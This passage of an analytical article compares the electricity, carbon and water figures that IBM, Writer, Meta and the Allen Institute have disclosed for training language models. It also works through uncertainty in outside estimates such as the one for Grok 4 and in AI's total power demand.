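On these numbers, IBM used about 11 times as much electricity per operation as Writer. The companies' different assumptions about power per GPU account for a factor of 2.3 in that gap. Writer's figure of 0.4 kilowatts supposedly includes data centre overhead, but that is the rated maximum for an Nvidia A100 chip alone, and the newer H100 can draw 0.7 kilowatts. Under IBM's assumptions, Writer's training would have used about 310 MWh for the same number of GPU-hours.

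The remaining factor of five comes from speed. Writer's computation and GPU-hours imply that each chip performed about 980 trillion operations per second, compared with 189 trillion for IBM and roughly 240 trillion for Meta. The University of Tübingen's *H100* specifications give a peak of 1,979 trillion at 16-bit precision, the usual format for training, but only with sparsity, a technique that skips some of the arithmetic. Without sparsity, the peak is half that, about 990 trillion. Writer would have had to run its chips at 99% of that peak for four weeks, and nobody runs chips that close to their peak for that long.

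The H100's peak doubles at 8-bit precision, so Writer's implied speed would be about half of that peak. This is fast but conceivable if every chip was an H100. Writer reports using 512 H100s in one answer and a mix of A100s and H100s in another. A100s peak at 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit training and have no 8-bit floating-point mode, so a mixed cluster could hardly have reached the implied average.

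The GPU-hours fit the rest of Writer's answer, since 512 chips running for four weeks make 344,000 GPU-hours. If the computation figure is the mistake, the energy figure could still be about right. If the computation figure is correct and the chips ran at Meta's speed, Writer needed about 1.4 million GPU-hours and, on IBM's power assumptions, nearly 1,300 MWh. The scorers awarded points for both numbers because the index gives credit for explaining the method and does not require the answers to agree.

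IBM's figures also contain an unexplained discrepancy. The company reports training on 768 chips over 120 days, which would be 2.2 million GPU-hours if the chips ran throughout. That is 2.7 times the GPU-hours it used to calculate energy use. The run may have had long pauses, or other jobs may have used the cluster. But idle chips that are switched on still draw power, which IBM's calculation leaves out.

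### Carbon and water factors

The carbon figures add little information to the energy figures. IBM and Writer both multiplied energy use by 0.39 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, the US average. Dividing Meta's location-based emissions by its chips' energy use also gives 0.39 for both Llama 4 models. Readers therefore can't learn much from the three companies' figures about the grids that supplied the training runs. Meta reports zero market-based emissions because it buys clean electricity, which it says matches all of its use.

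Meta's energy figure also looks low. The company's model card, reproduced on Microsoft Azure's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* page, describes the 700 watts as peak power per GPU adjusted for power usage efficiency. But 700 watts is exactly the H100's rated maximum, so the figure includes no visible allowance for cooling.

To estimate water use, IBM applied a factor of 2.83 litres per kilowatt-hour and Writer applied 0.2, a 14-fold difference. IBM took its factor from a snapshot of its own data centre in April 2025, months after it released the model. Writer took its factor from "recent literature" and called the result a lower bound. Data centres do differ this much, because some evaporate water to cool their equipment and others recirculate it. But Writer didn't measure its providers' water use, so its lower figure isn't evidence that its training run was more efficient than IBM's.

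### What the final training run leaves out

All three companies' figures cover only the final run. Writer puts its total computation, including experiments and abandoned runs, at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 25 times that of the final run. At the same energy per operation, the total would use about 3,500 MWh instead of 140. That much computation is hard to reconcile with Writer's stated compute budget of $6 million, which would buy 2.7 million GPU-hours at the $2.25 per GPU-hour that IBM assumes. This is about a third of the GPU-hours the computation would need at Writer's implied speed.

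IBM reports using 7.7 million GPU-hours to develop the whole Granite 3.0 family. Under IBM's own power assumptions, that is about 7,000 MWh. The 8B model's final run accounted for 11% of the GPU-hours. Some of the rest went to the final runs of smaller models in the family, so it isn't all overhead for the 8B model.

Meta gives no total for Llama 4. It trained Scout and Maverick partly on the outputs of a larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, which it was still training when it released them. The 1,999 tonnes of emissions do not include Behemoth, which needs about 17 times as much computation per token because it has 288 billion active parameters, compared with 17 billion each for Scout and Maverick.

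The most detailed account of a whole project covers Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured each GPU's power more than once a second. They multiplied the result by 1.74 to include the rest of the server and networking equipment, and by a PUE of 1.2. The energy column below shows the emissions they reported divided by the carbon intensity they used, except for the final runs, where they give the energy directly.

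| Part of the Olmo 3 project | GPU-hours | Energy | Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 1.49 million | 1,947 MWh | 647 tonnes |
| Experiments and failed runs | 6.85 million | about 8,300 MWh | 2,757 tonnes |
| Generating synthetic training data | 4.87 million (a different chip) | about 2,030 MWh | 675 tonnes |
| Manufacturing the hardware | – | – | 172 tonnes |
| Total | about 13.2 million | about 12,300 MWh | about 4,251 tonnes |

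Development took 82% of the GPU-hours, excluding the synthetic data, compared with about half in an earlier study of models from the same institute. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of stages in modern training, each of which needs its own experiments. Experiments made up 68.5% of the computation for pretraining, where the final run is very large, but more than 91% for every later stage.

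Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, add to this. They learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and is rewarded for correct answers. Olmo's attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens each. The final stages specific to the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model used 98 MWh, which is 17 times as much as those for the version without long reasoning but only 5% of the energy for all the final runs. When experiments are included, reinforcement learning took 17% of the GPU-hours, again excluding the synthetic data.

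Olmo 3's figures also provide a check on IBM's and Meta's power assumptions. Its final runs used 1.31 kilowatt-hours per GPU-hour in total, compared with 0.91 for IBM and 0.7 for Meta. The gap is mostly because IBM and Meta left out the equipment around the chips. At Olmo 3's rate, IBM's final run would have used about 1,090 MWh and Meta's about 9,700 MWh.

The water figures are not comparable because they cover different uses. Olmo's data centre recirculates its cooling water and consumes none on site, so all of the project's 15.8 million litres of operational water use came from power stations. Morrison and colleagues would have reported zero if they had counted only on-site water, as is usual for data centres. IBM's factor describes water use at its data centre.

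No single multiplier converts a final training run's emissions into a whole project's. *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint* gives the final run's share of project emissions as 50% for the first OLMo models, 37% for BLOOM (an open model from 2022) and 4% for Moshi, a speech model. For large companies, the best evidence is about spending. Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate by Denain and Wu of Epoch AI that final runs took 10–23% of research computing expenditure at three major AI companies. The final run's share of Olmo's GPU-hours, 18%, falls within that range, although spending and energy use need not be proportional.

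### Published figures that do not isolate training

Mistral's 2025 life-cycle study of Mistral Large 2 reported a footprint of about 20,400 tonnes of CO2 equivalent and 281 million litres of water, but these totals combine training with 18 months of use. Without a breakdown, outsiders can't tell how much came from training. It would account for about 2,000 tonnes if it were a tenth of the emissions, and more than 18,000 if it were nine-tenths.

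Google's August 2025 study estimates that the median text prompt in the Gemini app uses 0.24 watt-hours of energy and 0.26 millilitres of water, and emits 0.03 grams of CO2 equivalent. The study does not cover training. The carbon figure is market-based; generating the same electricity at the US average carbon intensity would emit about 0.09 grams. Nobody can work out from such figures how much energy Google used to train Gemini, because a model's energy use per prompt depends on its size and the hardware that runs it, and hardly at all on how long it trained.

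### How well outsiders can estimate

For models with no training figures, researchers estimate the computation used in training and convert it to energy and emissions. Wang and colleagues tested this approach on popular Hugging Face models whose developers had published emissions. They found 338 such models and discarded 46 whose figures were plainly wrong or implausible. For example, one text classifier's stated emissions were 0.04 grams, which corresponds to about one second of GPU time.

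For the remaining 292 models, the median error was 32%. About 74% of the estimates came within a factor of two of the published figure, and 82% within a factor of three. Some of the larger errors were for well-documented models. For example, Wang and colleagues estimated 1,010 tonnes for Llama 3 70B, while Meta reported 1,900.

Estimates for closed models are probably less accurate. The researchers excluded the most extreme errors from these results and calibrated the method on the best-documented models. They could also usually find a model's size, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now withhold. The test covers only emissions. Developers have published electricity use for just 15 of the 5,227 popular models, too few for a comparable test of energy estimates.

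Stanford HAI's AI Index publishes estimates for some of the closed models. The 2026 edition puts training emissions at 5,184 tonnes for GPT-4, 59,200 for xAI's Grok 3 and 72,816 for Grok 4. The chapter with these estimates uses Epoch AI's data but does not show the calculation for each model.

The AI Index gives its Grok 4 estimate to five significant figures, which makes it look far more certain than it is. Epoch AI's estimate is about 154,000 tonnes, more than twice the AI Index figure. Epoch AI shows its working, which includes doubling the energy to allow for hardware other than GPUs. Without that step the result is about 76,000 tonnes, within 5% of the AI Index figure, so the two estimates may differ mainly in what they count.

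### A worked estimate for Grok 4

Epoch AI states every assumption in its estimate of Grok 4's training energy, so the estimate is a good one for testing how much each assumption matters. It starts with 246 million H100-hours, a figure Epoch AI inferred from what was known about Grok 3 and from xAI's often vague statements about how far it had scaled up. Epoch AI assumes that the chips drew three-quarters of their rated 700 watts on average, then multiplies by 2.03 to account for other hardware and by a PUE of 1.2, which gives about 310,000 MWh.

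The low and high cases in the table below use values from other sources. Olmo's GPUs drew about 90% of their rated power during the final runs, and Morrison and colleagues used 1.74 for other hardware. Specialised AI data centres in the US had an average PUE of 1.14 in 2023, according to a government-commissioned report that Epoch AI cites, while IBM used 1.3. No source gives a range for the chip-hours, so the low and high cases halve and double Epoch AI's figure. That margin isn't generous, because Wang and colleagues' estimates were often off by more than a factor of two for better-documented models.

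| Assumption | Low | Epoch AI | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-hours | 123 million | 246 million | 492 million |
| Average power, as a share of 700 watts | 75% | 75% | 90% |
| Multiplier for other hardware | 1.74 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| PUE | 1.14 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Training energy | about 130,000 MWh | about 310,000 MWh | about 820,000 MWh |

The high case is more than six times the low one, mostly because the estimates of chip-hours differ. With chip-hours fixed at 246 million, the range narrows to about 256,000–409,000 MWh, a factor of 1.6. A developer knows its chip-hours almost exactly, so xAI could remove most of the uncertainty by publishing that figure, without metering anything.

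Even the low case is about 170 times IBM's disclosed figure. Emissions estimates show the same imbalance between open and closed models. Wang and colleagues estimate that training all 5,227 popular Hugging Face models emitted about 60,000 tonnes, plus or minus 24,000. Both estimates for Grok 4 alone exceed that central estimate.

### From single models to AI's total electricity use

Analysts can estimate AI's total electricity use without training disclosures. They can count the chips that manufacturers sell, multiply by rated power and add an allowance for the rest of the data centre. Stanford HAI reports one such estimate from Epoch AI, which multiplied 11.8 gigawatts of AI chips by the end of 2025 by about 2.5 to get 29.6 gigawatts of data centre capacity.

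This method has its own uncertainties. Using Olmo's combined factor of 2.09 for other hardware and cooling would lower the total from 29.6 gigawatts to about 25. Stanford HAI also reports de Vries-Gao's estimate that AI systems' power demand was 9.4 gigawatts through 2024. The Epoch AI series gives 13.5 gigawatts for the end of that year, 44% more, although part of the gap reflects the difference between the power systems can draw and the power they actually draw. Running 29.6 gigawatts at full power for a year would take about 259 terawatt-hours (259 million MWh), but real use is lower because chips are sometimes idle and seldom draw their maximum.

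Estimates of the electricity used to train Grok 4 range from 0.05% to 0.3% of that 259 terawatt-hour total. Missing training figures therefore have little effect on estimates of AI's overall electricity use.

They add much more uncertainty to estimates of how that electricity is divided between developing models and running them. If final training runs account for 10–23% of the energy used to develop a model, as Denain and Wu found for expenditure, the whole Grok 4 project would have used between 0.6 and 8 terawatt-hours. Ten projects of that size in a year would use 2% to 32% of the 259 terawatt-hours. Forecasters need to know the actual share because the two kinds of demand grow for different reasons and can be in different places. Demand from training depends on how far a few companies scale up their next models, often at a handful of very large sites, while demand from use depends on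 how many people and businesses send requests.
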